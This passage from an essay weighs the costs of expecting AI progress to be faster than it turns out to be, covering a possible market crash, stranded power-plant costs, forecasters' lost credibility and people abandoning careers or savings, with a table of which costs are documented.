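Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, has warned that investors are putting trillions of dollars into AI because they expect progress to continue at its current rate. An unforeseen obstacle could therefore cause a financial crash, though he thinks a stall is unlikely.

Share prices can collapse when investors expect less growth, even if profits hold up. In a standard formula, a company is worth D/(r − g), where D is what it pays shareholders each year, r is the return they demand and g is the growth they expect. If r is 10% and g is 8%, the company is worth 50 times its yearly payout. If investors lower g to 5%, it is worth 20 times the payout, a fall of 60%.

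People who never bought AI shares would also suffer, because pension funds own those shares and construction firms and chip makers depend on AI investment. If that investment makes up 2% of a country's output and then halves, output could fall by up to 1% before any knock-on effects. Electricity customers could keep paying for years afterwards. If a utility builds a $3 billion power plant for data centres, spreads the cost evenly over 30 years, and loses those customers after five, it still has to recover $2.5 billion from its other customers unless it finds new buyers for the power.

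AI companies might disappoint investors more if customers are slow to adopt AI than if AI stops improving. If it stopped improving, the companies could stop paying for ever larger training runs and keep selling models that no longer went out of date. But even if AI kept improving, customers could take as long to reorganise around it as factory owners did around electricity. So investors should worry about slow adoption at least as much as about a ceiling on AI's abilities.

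### Credibility

Hinton now warns about the dangers of AI and spoke at a briefing for US senators in September 2026. Two months later, Jones cited the radiology forecast as a reason to be humble about predicting which jobs AI will erase. The interviewer Yascha Mounk tells a similar story in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026). In 2017, someone now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and told him that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Mounk says such episodes make him sympathetic to Narayanan's scepticism.

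A simple model shows how much one false alarm can weaken a forecaster's next warning. Suppose a minister thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. A careful forecaster warns of 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 20% of the cases where there is no danger, while an alarmist warns 80% of the time in both cases. If the minister puts the chance of some danger at 10%, a first warning should raise it to 16%. But if the forecaster has already given one false alarm, the minister should put the chance that the forecaster is careful at 20%, and a new warning should raise the chance of danger from 10% to 12%.

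Forecasters can protect themselves by stating probabilities. If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, that is hardly evidence against them. Hinton had no such defence when his forecast failed, because he had called it "completely obvious". However, the evidence that failed forecasts do lasting harm is anecdotal, and these stories don't show that any government ignored a sound warning because of an earlier false one.

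### Careers and savings

People also make personal decisions based on short timelines. Narayanan describes people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to replace them within a few years and are trying to get rich before their skills become worthless. He argues that if AI instead makes skilled people more productive, these people will have missed perhaps the best time in history to build their skills.

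Others might stop saving because they expect money to matter less after AGI. Someone who saves $10,000 a year from age 30 to 40 and earns 5% a year after inflation will have about $426,000 from those savings at 65. If they don't save during those ten years and AGI doesn't come, they have to save about $8,900 more a year for the next 25 years to catch up. A person who makes the same mistake at 55 has far less time to correct it.

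### Which costs are documented

| Cost | Evidence | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for AI that didn't deliver | Documented: the Strategic Computing Initiative and 17 years of extra Medicare payments | Governments can stop paying, but the money is gone |
| Rules against harms that never came | Documented for encryption, feared for AI | Usually, but it can take years |
| Neglect of existing problems | AI Now makes the case, but the cause is unproven | Later rules can't compensate everyone already harmed |
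| Too few radiologists | Surveys show some students lost interest; nobody has shown that this caused the shortage | Yes, with about five years of training |
| Unneeded data centres and power plants | Feared | Partly: other customers can use the power, but chips soon become obsolete |
| A financial crash | Feared | Markets usually recover, but some people lose jobs or homes |
| Lost credibility | Anecdotes | Slowly, with better forecasts |
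| Abandoned careers and savings | Anecdotes | Less easily with age |

The documented losses are modest, and the two failed programmes involved technology much older than current methods. Nobody has yet seen the largest losses, so a government can't assume that expecting too much of AI will lead to only small ones.

### What the preparation is still worth

People who expect rapid progress can reply that most of their preparations would be useful anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the same ones even though they expect slow change. If progress is slow, a government mainly loses what it spent on hurrying and on measures that only make sense for far more capable AI. Similarly, a safety funder who spends too early gets less research for the money.

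They can also point to past forecasts of what AI would be able to do, including the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters badly underestimated AI in mathematics. In 2023, a forecast that someone would use AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis within three years would have sounded absurd. Anyone who had learned from radiology to dismiss every bold forecast would also have underestimated AI in mathematics.

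A better lesson from radiology is that forecasts about what hospitals and companies will do deserve more scepticism than forecasts about what AI will be able to do. Adoption can still be fast where one company makes the decision and mistakes do little harm. According to Works in Progress, machines already make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.
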